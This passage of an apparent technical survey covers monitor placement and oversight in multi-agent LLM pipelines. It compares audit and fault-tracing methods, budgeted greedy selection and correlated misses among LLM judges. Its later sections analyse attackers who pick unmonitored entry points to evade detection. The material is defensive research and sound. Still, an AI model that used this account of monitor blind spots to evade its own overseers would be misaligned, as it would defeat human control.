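| 20%, BRA-Audit | 0.760 | 2.84 | 6.90 | 0.757 | 13.14 | 33.2 |
| 40%, random | 0.820 | 1.76 | 8.01 | 0.821 | 9.13 | 37.4 |
| 40%, BRA-Audit | 0.860 | 1.81 | 8.18 | 0.902 | 9.38 | 38.5 |
| 60%, BRA-Audit | 0.873 | 1.35 | 9.57 | 0.906 | 7.17 | 42.9 |
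| 100% | 0.893 | 0.94 | 11.31 | 0.897 | 5.64 | 46.8 |

At a 40% budget, BRA-Audit scored 0.040 higher than random placement on BBH and 0.081 higher on the research task. The BBH gain amounts to six of the 150 questions. The researchers ran each configuration three times, with a standard deviation below 2%, so variation between runs probably doesn't explain the whole gain. A different set of questions could still produce a noticeably larger or smaller gain.

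The budget mattered about as much as the placement. On BBH, random audits at a 40% budget beat BRA-Audit's choices at 20% by 0.060, which is more than the gain from better placement at 40%. On the research task, the extra budget added 0.064 and better placement added 0.081. An overseer with poor information about the graph might therefore gain more from running more audits than from refining their placement.

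BRA-Audit produced better results than random placement but used slightly more tokens, both for rework and in total. The paper doesn't state whether random placement also had to include the final agent. If it didn't, some of BRA-Audit's gain may have come from that requirement rather than from the exposure rule.

Wang and colleagues also removed each part of the exposure weight in turn. On AgentsNet, a set of coordination problems on networks of agents, the full method scored 0.821. The score fell to 0.758 without the time since the last audit and to 0.793 without the descendant count, so time contributed more than twice as much. Even without the descendant count, the method uses the graph to determine which audit points cut which paths, so the smaller drop does not show that the graph was unimportant.

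Heavier checking could still outperform BRA-Audit on AgentsNet. A method in which agents inspect their peers every round scored 0.836 with 65,800 tokens, and a debate-based method scored 0.866 with 76,100. BRA-Audit used 54,500. Its token use rose quickly with group size, from 18,900 with four agents to 102,800 with 16, partly because larger groups used more tokens even without audits.

### Several checks on the same error

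In both sets of experiments, a monitor could reject an output and stop it from spreading. Singh and Pawar instead passed corrections forward to the next agent in their financial pipeline. The check after the Researcher flagged 75.4% of the 346 wrong figures, the one after the Analyst flagged 51.7%, and the one after the Writer flagged 10.7%. Together, the second and third checks found only 1.5% that the first had missed. Singh and Pawar conclude that a company should pay for the first check before the others, and that the third is not worth its cost when money is short.

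Their measurements support this advice for detecting errors but not for removing them. The first check flagged three quarters of the wrong figures, but 70.2% still appeared in the Analyst's text, so the Analyst must have repeated many of the flagged figures. After the second check, the share fell to 24.6%. With only the first check, about 46% would have survived in the final report if the later agents had kept wrong figures at the same rates as in the run without checks. The share was 16.2% with all three checks and 60.7% with none.

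The third check's low result is also partly due to the earlier checks, which left far fewer wrong figures to find. The third check was still weaker, flagging roughly 43% of the wrong figures present when it ran, compared with roughly 78% for the first check and 74% for the second.

All the errors in this experiment began at the Researcher, which gives early checks an advantage. In a real pipeline, the Analyst can divide by the wrong number and the Writer can misread a trend, and a check after the Researcher would miss both errors.

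### False alarms

More audits also give monitors more chances to reject sound work. In Wang and colleagues' runs without malicious agents, BRA-Audit's false-alarm rate was zero at 20% coverage. It rose to 4.7% on BBH and 6% on the research task at 40% coverage, and to 12% and 16%, respectively, at full coverage.

A simple calculation comes close to the increase at full coverage. If each audit has the same independent chance of a false alarm, then moving from 40% to 100% coverage gives 2.5 times as many chances. The BBH rate should rise from 4.7% to about 11%, and the research rate from 6% to about 14%. (The same rule predicts three or four false alarms in each set of runs at 20% coverage, where the researchers saw none.)

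The burden on an overseer depends on how common real errors are. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 runs contain an error. At the BBH rates, auditing everything would send back about 118 sound runs, and auditing 40% would send back about 46. The experiments on restoring performance put malicious agents in every run, so they make additional audits look more valuable than they would be in a pipeline that usually works.

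False alarms can also affect output quality. On the research task, the score was slightly lower with full auditing (0.897) than with 60% coverage (0.906). The difference is too small to show that the additional audits did harm, but they did not visibly improve the score.

Better monitors can reduce false alarms without being moved. In MAS-Shield, the small models alone raised false alarms in 10.9% to 12.7% of cases, depending on the network. Adding the panel of larger models reduced this to between 1.9% and 3.1%. Singh and Pawar used software to compare figures with reference values. Only one of its 266 interventions rejected a correct figure, but few pipelines have reference values for everything their agents write.

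In about a third of the cases that Singh and Pawar's checks caught, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent did not replace it with the correct one. Reports from the pipeline with all three checks scored 3.93 out of 5 for internal consistency, compared with 4.44 when the only check came at the end. The judge that gave these scores could not see the correct figures, so it could penalize a missing figure but not reward the removal of a false one.

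### Recording outputs to find a fault's source

A company that wants to repair a faulty agent needs to know which one caused the problem. AgentSoV is designed for this. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from a method for factories, where a defect at one station can show up in measurements at later stations. They divide a run into stages and describe each one with two equations:

x(k) = F x(k−1) + B u(k) + H z(k) + w(k),

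y(k) = C x(k) + v(k).

The vector x(k) describes the state of the work at stage k, and u(k) describes the information that enters the stage. The term z(k) represents a fault at the stage and is zero in a normal run. The vector y(k) is what a monitor can record, such as a numerical representation of an agent's reply. The matrix F determines how much of one stage's state carries over to the next, B and H determine how inputs and faults enter the state, and C determines which parts of the state a monitor can record. The terms w(k) and v(k) are random noise.

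In a chain with the same matrices at every stage, a fault at stage k appears at a later stage m as

C F^(m−k) H z(k).

In the paper's example, F carries forward 0.9 of a retrieval error and adds 0.3 of it to the reasoning component. For an agent that corrected retrieval errors, the 0.9 would be smaller. For an acyclic graph with several inputs, the model adds the effects along all paths.

To locate a fault, AgentSoV proceeds in four steps:

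1. It fits the matrices to runs without faults.
2. For a failed run, it predicts what each stage should have produced and subtracts the prediction from the recorded output.
3. It calculates the pattern of differences that a fault at each stage would cause. A fault can't affect stages that came before it.
4. It looks for a small number of faults whose combined patterns best match the observed differences.

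When a stage produces a very unusual output, a fault in an earlier stage may explain both that output and several later ones.

The same patterns help an overseer decide which stages to record. For each stage, AgentSoV calculates an information matrix I(m), which describes how clearly the recorded output would reveal each possible fault above the normal noise. It chooses a set S of at most b stages to maximize

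log det(Σₘ I(m) + η 1), over all m in S,

where 1 is the identity matrix and η is a tiny positive number that keeps the logarithm defined.

An example with two possible faults shows what the determinant does. Suppose that either Researcher A finds a wrong price or the Writer makes a poor choice, and both faults change the Writer's draft and the Executor's order in the same way. Each of those two outputs then gives a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). Researcher A's findings reveal only the price fault and give a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Leaving out η:

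- Recording the Writer and the Executor gives rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), with determinant 0. The overseer has two recordings but still can't tell the faults apart.
- Recording Researcher A and the Executor gives rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), with determinant 1. If the order is wrong but the price is right, the fault lies with the Writer.

The Writer and the Executor were the best pair for detecting errors, so the monitors that detect errors best can be poor at tracing faults. The log-determinant has diminishing returns, unlike BRA-Audit's objective. Greedy placement would therefore have the 63% guarantee if the overseer measured the criterion relative to its value with no recordings. The guarantee would apply to this information score, not to the share of faults located correctly.

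### How well AgentSoV located faults

On Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs a web-searching agent, a coder and a computer terminal, AgentSoV identified the faulty step in 39.3% of failed runs. GPT-5.5 was right in 31.5% when it read each run all at once, and random guessing was right in 13.6%. On BFCL, a benchmark of tool use, the figures were 37.5%, 16.5% and 11.7%. AgentSoV took about 0.02 seconds per BFCL run and made no language-model calls, so it can quickly suggest where a person should look first, although it picks the wrong step more often than the right one.

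These results come from recording every stage. When Zhang and colleagues recorded only 10% of the stages, accuracy on Magentic-One was as good as with all of them. On BFCL, recording more stages improved accuracy. BFCL's runs come from a single agent that repeatedly calls tools, so they are weak evidence about where to place monitors among several agents.

The Magentic-One result shows that many recordings were redundant, but the researchers did not test a random 10% of stages, which might have worked as well as choosing them by log-determinant. There were also only 54 failed runs, so each one changes the accuracy by almost two percentage points.

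In another test, the researchers hid all the outputs of one type of agent at a time. On Magentic-One, hiding the web-searching agent's outputs caused the largest loss of accuracy. On AEGIS, a set of runs in which five agents work along an acyclic graph, hiding Agent 4 did the most harm, but hiding Agent 1 or Agent 5 improved the results because their outputs had obscured the patterns left by faults elsewhere. In theory, recording another stage never lowers the log-determinant. The improvement shows that the fitted model did not match the runs well enough for the same to be true of accuracy.

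AgentSoV can also estimate a stage's influence by setting its input to zero in the fitted equations and predicting the final output. On Magentic-One, the average influence ranged from below 0.1 at several middle stages to about 1.1 at stage 20. The stages where failures began had a mean influence of about 0.5, and many were below 0.3, so an overseer who recorded only the most influential stages would miss many of them. The estimate assumes that effects add up linearly. CAIR reruns the agents, but nobody did this to test AgentSoV's estimate.

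Influence also faded with distance. The average influence on a failing stage was 0.40 for the input just before it and 0.13 for an input four stages earlier. Descendant count gives a reader four stages away the same weight as the next reader, so it would overstate the influence of early inputs in this system.

Modelling the connections helped much more on BFCL than on AEGIS, which has the structure closest to the six-agent pipeline. On BFCL, setting F to zero, which removes any effect of one stage's state on the next, lowered accuracy from 37.5% to 27.6%. On AEGIS, where several agents can be at fault at once, AgentSoV identified the exact set of faulty agents in 46.8% of runs with the connections and 46.7% without them. One possible reason for the small difference on AEGIS is that each call's input already contains the earlier replies.

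### The three methods compared

The table compares the three methods. The gains are in percentage points, or in hundredths of a point on scores from 0 to 1.

| | MAS-Shield | BRA-Audit | AgentSoV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Block harmful outputs | Catch and redo bad work at limited cost | Trace a fault after the run |
| Basis for placement | Degree plus betweenness plus closeness | Reduction in unchecked exposure | Log-determinant of information about faults |
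| What the overseer needs | The graph | The graph and the dates of past audits | Fault-free runs and a division of the work into stages |
| Gain over random placement | Star 5.1, chain 2.9, tree 2.9, cycle 0.3, complete 0.1 | BBH 4.0, research 8.1 | Not tested |
| Monitoring only the last agent | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Greedy guarantee | None | None | 63% of the best information score |

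Random placement is a weak baseline because it ignores everything the overseer knows. A simple rule, such as monitoring the last agent, would be a more useful comparison. In the parts-ordering pipeline, a monitor on the Executor has almost the same chance of detecting an error as one on the Writer, and it is in the best position to prevent a bad order. Wang and colleagues argue that an auditor at the end has too much text to read and acts too late, but they did not test one with the same budget. Such a test would also reveal another weakness of monitoring only the last agent, which is that the monitor has no answer to inspect if the system never produces one. This happened in 23 of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

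Comparison with a simple rule can change how results on locating faults are interpreted. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that always blames the last step without reading the run, and it was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. In most of those failures the agent gave up, and the labels put the fault where it gave up, usually at the end of the run. Replaying the run could confirm a decisive mistake in only 66 of the 596 failures in their main collection, and for failures of that kind the rule did little better than chance.

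Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how much a method beats the best of several rules that use only position, such as always choosing the first, middle or last step. AgentSoV's comparison included random guessing but none of these rules, so part of its 39% could come from patterns in where the faults occur. Tests of monitor placement could likewise report the gain over the best simple placement instead of over a random one.

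A plausible rule for choosing which decisions to check can do worse than choosing at random. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated the results of checking some of the decisions made by nine voting agents. The agents normally err 20% of the time, but in a tenth of cases they share a flawed source that makes them err much more often. One rule is to check the closest votes, where the agents disagree most. If the shared source raises the error rate to 80%, checking close votes leaves 7.9% of decisions wrong, compared with 9.1% for the same number of random checks. At 90%, it leaves 10.0% wrong, compared with 9.4% for random checks.

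The order reverses because a badly misled group tends to agree. At the 90% rate, about 24% of unanimous votes are wrong, so they should be checked first. Ranking the checks by how much each should reduce errors leaves only 6.7% of decisions wrong. These figures are calculated from invented error rates, not measured on real agents, but they support estimating each monitor's benefit instead of relying on a rule of thumb.

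Influence maximization makes such an estimate, but none of the three papers tests it. MAS-Shield uses only centrality. BRA-Audit uses a greedy algorithm but counts descendants as if every agent passed on every error. A direct test would measure how often each agent in a pipeline accepts errors, run the greedy algorithm with those rates, and compare its placement with placing monitors at central agents, at the last agent, or at random, all at the same cost.

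The comparisons with random placement also need larger and more varied systems. MAS-Shield's comparison used six workers, and the BRA-Audit tests with up to 16 agents did not include random placement. Several researchers worked on both methods, so a test by an independent team would add more than another by the same group. A good position for a monitor in one system could also be a poor one in another, because systems fail in different ways. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced 7% of Magentic-One's failures to a fabrication, compared with 39% of CaptainAgent's. In 20% of CaptainAgent's failures, the problem began when the manager gave the group the wrong task.

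Zhang and colleagues note that no benchmark exists for placing monitors on a budget. Yu and colleagues' benchmark on error propagation provides some of the parts needed for one. It makes a small edit to one agent's output, leaves unrelated text unchanged, and has a separate judge grade the final answer. It can also disable one role, restore it, or change only the style of its prompt as a control. Researchers could compare placement methods by adding monitors to these runs and giving each method the same errors and budget.

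If two placements lead to accuracies near 90% that differ by 3 percentage points, as on MAS-Shield's chain, such a benchmark would need about 1,600 independent runs of each placement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving both placements the same tasks and errors would reduce that number.

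## Few strong monitors or many weak ones

The calculations so far give every monitor the same price, and most of them assume that it never misses an error. Even the BRA-Audit tests varied only the number of audits. In practice, an overseer may have to choose between a cheap classifier, a large model with search tools and an engineer who reads the output for ten minutes. The budget then limits total cost:

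maximize f(S) subject to Σ c(m) ≤ B, over all monitors m in S.

Here c(m) is the price of monitor m and B is the budget. A candidate is a type of monitor placed at a particular agent, such as a classifier on Researcher A or an engineer on the Executor.

### Gain per unit of cost

The ordinary greedy algorithm can waste this budget because it doesn't account for price. Suppose the overseer has $10, and a perfect monitor costs $10 on the Writer and $2 on any other agent in the parts-ordering pipeline. With every arrow at 0.5, a monitor on the Writer has the highest chance of detecting an error, so the algorithm spends the whole budget on it. That monitor detects 51% of errors. Monitors on the other five agents also cost $10 in total, and together they detect 92%.

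The usual repair is to divide each marginal gain by its price and buy the affordable monitor with the highest ratio:

[f(S ∪ {m}) − f(S)] / c(m).

This rule selects the five cheap monitors, but it can fail badly. Suppose the only candidates are the $10 monitor on the Writer and a one-cent format check that catches 0.1% of errors. The format check adds 10 percentage points of detection per dollar and the Writer's monitor adds 5.1, so the rule selects the format check first. The remaining $9.99 is not enough for the Writer's monitor, so the pipeline detects 0.1% of errors instead of 51%. An even cheaper and weaker check would make the result worse.

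*Practical Budgeted Submodular Maximization* (Feldman, Nutov and Shoham, 2020) traces the ratio rule's failure to cases where one item holds most of the value but needs a large share of the budget, and the items picked earlier leave too little for it. The simplest fix is to compare the ratio rule's set with the best single monitor and keep the better one. The paper proves that this guarantees at least 42.7% of the best possible value, and *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021) shows that the exact guarantee is no higher than 42.9%.

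Sviridenko restored the full 63% in *A note on maximizing a submodular set function* (2004). The method tries every starting set of up to three monitors that fits within the budget, extends each one with the ratio rule, and returns the best result. One of those starting sets contains the three most valuable monitors in the best solution, so monitors with better ratios can no longer crowd them out. Feldman and colleagues later proved that starting sets of two are enough.

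| Method | Guaranteed share of the best value |
|---|---|
| Ratio rule alone | None |
| Better of the ratio rule's set and the best single monitor | About 43% |
| Best set made by adding one affordable monitor at any stage of the ratio rule | 50% |
| The method above, repeated from every possible first monitor | 61.7% |
| Ratio rule from every starting set of up to two | 63.2% |

With 100 candidates, there are 161,700 possible starting sets of three but only 4,950 of two. Dutta and colleagues note that practitioners often run the ratio rule alone because it is faster. An overseer who does this should at least compare the result with the best single monitor, which takes almost no extra time. A six-agent pipeline with one type of monitor has only 64 possible sets, so the overseer can check them all.

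These guarantees require a monotone, submodular objective. Detection qualifies, but interception does not.

### Placing correctors among weak agents

*How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (Itkin, 2026) uses budgeted greedy to choose where to put a few strong correctors in a large group of cheap, unreliable agents. Each agent has a numerical belief, which it repeatedly moves towards the average of its neighbours' beliefs. An anchor of strength κ also pulls every agent towards the truth, but some agents have a bias that pushes them away from it. A corrector at agent i pulls that agent back towards the truth with strength wᵢ.

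A matrix M(R) describes the group when the correctors are at the set of agents R. The diagonal entry for agent i is its number of neighbours plus κ, plus wᵢ if it has a corrector. The entry for each pair of neighbours is −1, and all other entries are 0. If the vector g lists the agents' biases, their final errors are M(R)⁻¹g. Itkin measures the group's error by

H(R) = tr M(R)⁻¹,

the sum of the diagonal entries of the inverse. Each of these entries is the distance between an agent's final belief and the truth for each unit of its own bias. A corrector at agent i reduces H by

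Δᵢ(R) = wᵢ ‖M(R)⁻¹eᵢ‖² / (1 + wᵢ [M(R)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ),

where eᵢ is 1 at agent i and 0 elsewhere. The vector M(R)⁻¹eᵢ lists how far a unit of bias at agent i moves every agent, so the numerator works like a centrality score. The denominator reduces the benefit of adding more strength at the same place. Dividing Δᵢ by the corrector's price gives a centrality score per dollar, which the algorithm recalculates after each purchase because every new corrector changes M.

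The reduction in H is submodular even when correctors differ in strength. The proof depends on M being symmetric with no positive off-diagonal entries, which ensures that its inverse has no negative entries. Strengthening one corrector therefore never increases the gain from another, so the ratio rule with Sviridenko's starting sets achieves at least 63% of the largest possible reduction.

The best position depends on the anchor. Suppose all eight arrows in the six-agent pipeline carried influence both ways and every corrector had a strength of 1. With κ at 0.1, the Writer has the highest gain, followed by the Planner and Researcher C (tied), Researchers A and B (tied), and the Executor. With κ at 1, the order reverses exactly. When the anchor is weak, agents depend on their neighbours, so correcting the best-connected one helps most. A strong anchor keeps errors local, and correcting poorly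 connected agents then helps more because they have fewer neighbours to dilute their bias. With κ at 0.1, the highest gain is only 7% above the lowest, so a small difference in price could change the choice.

### Spreading the budget or concentrating it

In this model, the choice between a few strong correctors and many weaker ones depends on how strength grows with cost. Let w(c) be the strength that c dollars buys. For a group in which every agent reads every other, Itkin proves two results:

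- If w is concave, meaning that each extra dollar buys less strength than the last, the best plan divides the budget equally among all N agents.
- If (N + κ + w) w″ ≥ 3(w′)² at every cost up to the whole budget, the best plan spends everything on one corrector.

The second condition is stricter than increasing returns. Each additional unit of a corrector's strength adds less benefit, so strength must grow fast enough with cost to make up for this. For example, if w(c) = c² and the group has 100 agents, the condition holds only for budgets up to about 4.5. Above that, the theorem no longer supports using a single corrector.

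Correctors can also be wrong. When each one pulls the agents towards its own slightly mistaken belief, stronger correction removes more of the agents' bias but adds more of the correctors' bias. This limits how much correction is useful, even if it takes no extra resources.

To measure w(c), Itkin tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The factual test had 200 items, each with some evidence, a correct answer and a plausible fabrication. Each model saw every item with the answers in both orders. The score is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so guessing scores 0.5. In the code test, the models had to identify what a short program would print.

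| Parameters (billions) | Factual checking | Code tracing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.86 | About 0.5 |
| 1.7 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| 4 | About 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 8 | About 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 14 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 32 | About 0.96 | About 0.72 |

Increasing model size has clear diminishing returns for factual checking. The same is true for mathematical checking, although scores kept rising up to 4 billion parameters and levelled off near 0.98. Gemma-4 models, from a different developer, showed the same pattern on the factual test. If price is proportional to size, a budget for factual checking is better spent on several small models than on one large one.

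Itkin describes code tracing as having increasing returns and recommends concentrating the budget there. The scores support this only partly. The score rises by 0.030 per billion parameters between the 1.7 and 4 billion models, 0.010 between 4 and 8, and 0.020 between 8 and 14, so returns do not increase steadily. Elsewhere in the paper, Itkin weights a corrector that is right with probability q by 2q − 1, which is zero for a guesser. By that measure, the 4-billion and 14-billion models provide almost the same value per billion parameters (0.030 and 0.031). The scores better support the conclusion that models with 1.7 billion parameters or fewer are useless for this task, however many the overseer buys. On harder programs, even the largest model did little better than guessing.

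These scores come from choosing between two answers. A monitor in a pipeline usually receives a single output and must detect whether anything in it is wrong, so quality could level off at a much larger size.

### How well the model fits pipelines

Itkin also tested placement with 25 copies of Qwen3-1.7B, six of them fixed to a false answer. The agents voted on a question with no content, so they could only copy their neighbours. They needed about 1.7 correctors at the best-connected positions to have an even chance of reaching the true answer, but about 7 at random positions. Itkin then gave the agents evidence of their own. As the evidence became more complete, the advantage of the best-connected positions fell from 75 percentage points to zero. A Writer that can check a supplier's website may therefore depend less on where correctors are placed than one that can only read the researchers'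 reports.

Most pipelines also lack the two-way influence that the theorem requires. For directed graphs, Itkin replaces the number of neighbours in M with the number of incoming arrows, and leaves the guarantee as an open question because M is no longer symmetric. In an acyclic pipeline, the answer is easy to work out. With the agents listed in order, all the entries on one side of the diagonal are 0, and the error measure becomes

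H(R) = Σᵢ 1 / (κ + in-degree(i) + wᵢ),

with wᵢ set to 0 for agents that have no corrector. The gains now simply add up, so greedy is exactly optimal when prices are equal. But the formula does not include the agents' readers. With κ and every corrector's strength at 1, a corrector gains 0.50 at the Planner and 0.05 at the Writer, and the Planner would score 0.50 even if nobody read its questions. H is therefore a poor objective for a one-way pipeline.

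The expected squared error, the sum of the squares of all the entries of M⁻¹, does depend on the number of readers. With the same settings, a corrector reduces it by 1.48 at the Planner, 0.38 at Researcher C, 0.32 at Researcher A or B, and 0.11 at the Writer or the Executor. The Writer was the best position for interception, but it scores low here because, in the model, errors shrink when the Writer averages its inputs. That assumption is reasonable for three cost estimates but not for account numbers, because averaging a right one with a wrong one produces a wrong number.

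A corrector also differs from a monitor that raises alarms, because it always pulls its agent towards the truth, while an alarm has no effect until someone acts on it. The closest equivalent to a corrector in a pipeline is a reviewer that rewrites an agent's output. For detection, the overseer can still use the ratio rule and the comparison of quality with cost, but needs a different objective.

### Monitors that miss the same errors

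Using several weak monitors works best when they miss different errors. Suppose three monitors read the Writer's draft, each catches 60% of errors, and the overseer acts if any of them raises an alarm. If their misses are independent, all three miss an error with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so together they catch about 94%. If they all miss the same errors, they catch only 60%, the same as one monitor alone.

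A simple model covers the cases in between. With probability ρ, all three monitors give the same verdict, and otherwise they decide independently. The correlation between any two monitors' misses is then ρ, and together they catch

1 − [0.4ρ + 0.064(1 − ρ)].

| Correlation between misses | Errors caught by at least one of three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 0.21 | 87% |
| 0.39 | 80% |
| 0.56 | 75% |
| 1 | 60% |

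Suppose one strong monitor costs as much as the three weak ones and catches 85%. The weak monitors are better only if their correlation is below about 0.26.

The rule for combining alarms matters too. If the overseer acts only when at least two of the three monitors raise an alarm, independent monitors catch just 65% of errors. Acting on any alarm catches more errors but produces more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 5% of sound drafts, three independent ones together flag 14%, while three identical ones flag 5%.

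### How correlated language-model judges are

The three middle correlations in the table come from recent measurements of language models used as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify how one sentence relates to another, on 1,000 items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

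n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges. Nine judges were worth about 2.2, and no number of judges with that correlation could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of these items were ambiguous, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people, so a few shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But the correlation was 0.44 on a separate test with fixed answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation on the original task to 0.46.

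Using models from different companies helped little. Kohli found that the correlation between two judges was only about 0.05 higher when they came from the same family than when they came from different ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors.

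Mixing strong and weak models did more to make the judges independent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 on one dataset. However, a majority vote of the three leading models from different companies was right 93.3% of the time on that dataset, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. Adding much weaker judges can lower accuracy even when it makes the panel more independent.

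Voting also discards correct minority verdicts. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Running the same model several times adds even less independent evidence than using different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates. Across four datasets, the correlation between errors was 0.73 to 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models.

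A monitor can also make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. On one benchmark in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A monitor that works out its own answer and raises an alarm only if the agent's answer is different would approve those shared errors.

All these studies gave several models the same items. Monitors at different agents read different text, which could make their misses less similar. More errors still survived in Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline than would have survived independent checks, although software did the checking there.

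The greedy guarantee for detection still holds when monitors' misses are correlated, because a new monitor helps only in runs where all the others miss the error. However, an overseer who assumes that misses are independent can misjudge the gains. For three identical monitors that each catch 60% of errors, the overseer would expect gains of 60, 24 and 10 percentage points, but the actual gains are 60, 0 and 0.

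To estimate the gains correctly, the overseer can insert known errors into recorded runs, give each candidate monitor the output it would read, and record which errors it catches. When applying the ratio rule, the overseer can then count only the errors that the monitors already chosen would miss. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of judges settled after about 200 items, so a useful test may not need to be large. The overseer should also test the monitors on outputs without errors, because a cheap monitor that catches errors the others miss may be flagging almost everything.

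## Sources that react to monitoring and channels missing from the graph

The placements so far rest on the assumption that each agent makes errors at a fixed rate, wherever the monitors are. But an attacker who knows where the monitors are can start the attack at the agent where they are least likely to detect it. Ordinary errors can shift the same way without anyone intending it. If a company repairs only the agents whose mistakes its monitors find, a growing share of the remaining mistakes will come from agents the monitors don't cover.

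In the parts-ordering pipeline, with one monitor and every arrow at 0.5, a monitor on the Writer has the highest average detection rate, 51%. But the Writer never reads the Executor's output, so a monitor there never detects errors that begin at the Executor. A monitor on the Executor has almost the same average and detects at least 25% of errors from any source. Every other position has a worst case of zero, because no other agent receives the Executor's errors.

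To compare placements by their worst case, let F_s(S) be the probability that an error beginning at agent s reaches at least one monitor in the set S. The overseer then maximizes

V(S) = min F_s(S), over every possible source s.

### The stealthy-diffusion game

Haghtalab, Laszka and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *Monitoring stealthy diffusion* for computer worms such as Stuxnet, which had to reach particular machines in an Iranian uranium plant undetected. In their game, played on a known network, a defender chooses k nodes to monitor from a list of permitted positions, and an attacker chooses one entry point from a set E that excludes the target. The worm then spreads by the independent cascade, or by a variant in which every infected node keeps trying to infect its neighbours. The defender's score is the probability that the worm reaches a monitor before the target, and a tie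 counts as a win for the attacker.

In the race against the target, the game measures time by counting arrows, which can give the wrong result for a pipeline. Suppose the Executor is the target and the error begins at Researcher C, one arrow away from both the Writer and the Executor. If the error travels along both arrows, it reaches the two agents at the same moment, and the game counts this tie as a loss for a monitor on the Writer. In the real pipeline, the Executor waits for the Writer's draft, so an alarm at the Writer could still stop the order. An overseer who uses this game should therefore measure time by the sequence in which the agents run.

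Haghtalab and colleagues analyse two kinds of attacker. The weaker one picks an entry point at random, with probabilities the defender knows. The defender's score is then submodular, so the greedy algorithm guarantees about 63% of the best possible score, apart from a small simulation error. They prove that guaranteeing more is NP-hard.

The stronger attacker sees the monitors first and picks the entry point that is worst for the defender. Guaranteeing any positive fraction of the best worst-case score against this attacker is NP-hard, even with almost ln|E| times as many monitors as the best placement uses. The proof uses a network where every entry point is two steps from the target and one step from certain monitor positions. The best placement of k monitors covers every entry point, so the defender always wins. If a placement leaves one entry point uncovered, the attacker starts there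 and the defender's score is zero. An algorithm that could always avoid a zero would therefore solve a hard version of set cover.

The problem is easier if more than k monitors are allowed. One method runs the greedy algorithm separately for each entry point and combines the results. Apart from simulation error, it comes within a fraction ε of the best score for k monitors, but it may need |E| × k × ln(1/ε) monitors. With ten entry points (|E| = 10), k = 3 and a target of 90% of the best score, that is 69 monitors. If every arrow always transmits, k × ln|E| monitors are enough to match the best score, or about seven in this example.

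The researchers tested their algorithms on random networks of 100 nodes and on a map of 68,526 internet networks. In each test, they randomly chose a target, ten entry points and ten permitted monitor positions, and gave every connection a value of 0.5. The greedy algorithm's placements performed close to the best placement against random entry points. Adding monitors beyond the fourth made little difference on the internet map.

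Against the stronger attacker, the method with the guarantee did worst once the researchers held it to the budget. Running greedy directly on the worst-case score was nearly optimal on the random networks, although it can fail badly on others. A faster method, which repeatedly finds the least protected entry point and adds the monitor that protects it most, also did reasonably well. On the internet map, the defender's score was roughly 0.8 against random entry points and about 0.6 against chosen ones. The tests had only ten permitted monitor positions, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would compare with thousands.

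### Why the worst case can defeat greedy

In *Robust Submodular Observation Selection*, Krause, McMahan and colleagues (2008) study how to choose observations that work well for several possible objectives at once. Each objective F_s is submodular, but the minimum of these objectives need not be. In the six-agent pipeline, a monitor on the Writer alone adds nothing to V, because errors at the Executor remain invisible. If the Executor already has a monitor, adding one on the Writer raises V from 0.25 to 0.50. The Writer monitor therefore adds more when another monitor is already in place, which submodularity forbids.

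Greedy can get stuck as a result. After it has chosen the Executor and the Writer, no third monitor improves V. Monitoring Researcher A leaves errors from Researcher B at 0.50, and vice versa. Because every option gains zero, greedy might pick the Planner, and then V stays at 0.50 whatever the fourth monitor is. Choosing A and B as the third and fourth monitors would have raised V to 0.75.

Krause and colleagues' remedy is to set a target c and stop giving credit for a source once its detection reaches c. With n possible sources, greedy then maximizes

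(1/n) Σₛ min(F_s(S), c).

This average is submodular, and it equals c only when every source reaches the target. The algorithm searches for the highest value of c it can reach. With c at 0.75, greedy selection picks the Writer, the Executor, and Researchers A and B, which is the best set of four. A third monitor on Researcher A now raises the average, even though B is still the weak point.

In general, this method may need more monitors than the best placement, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of sources. Haghtalab and colleagues note that this guarantee improves on their own bound, where the factor grows with the number of sources itself.

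### Choosing the monitored agent at random

An overseer with one monitor can raise the worst-case chance of detection above 25% by choosing the monitor's position at random before each run. The source may know the probabilities but must not know which position was drawn. The table gives the chance of detection for two fixed positions and two random plans. Plan 1 monitors the Executor 40% of the time and the Writer 60%. Plan 2 monitors the Executor 40% of the time, the Writer 30%, and Researchers A and B 15% each.

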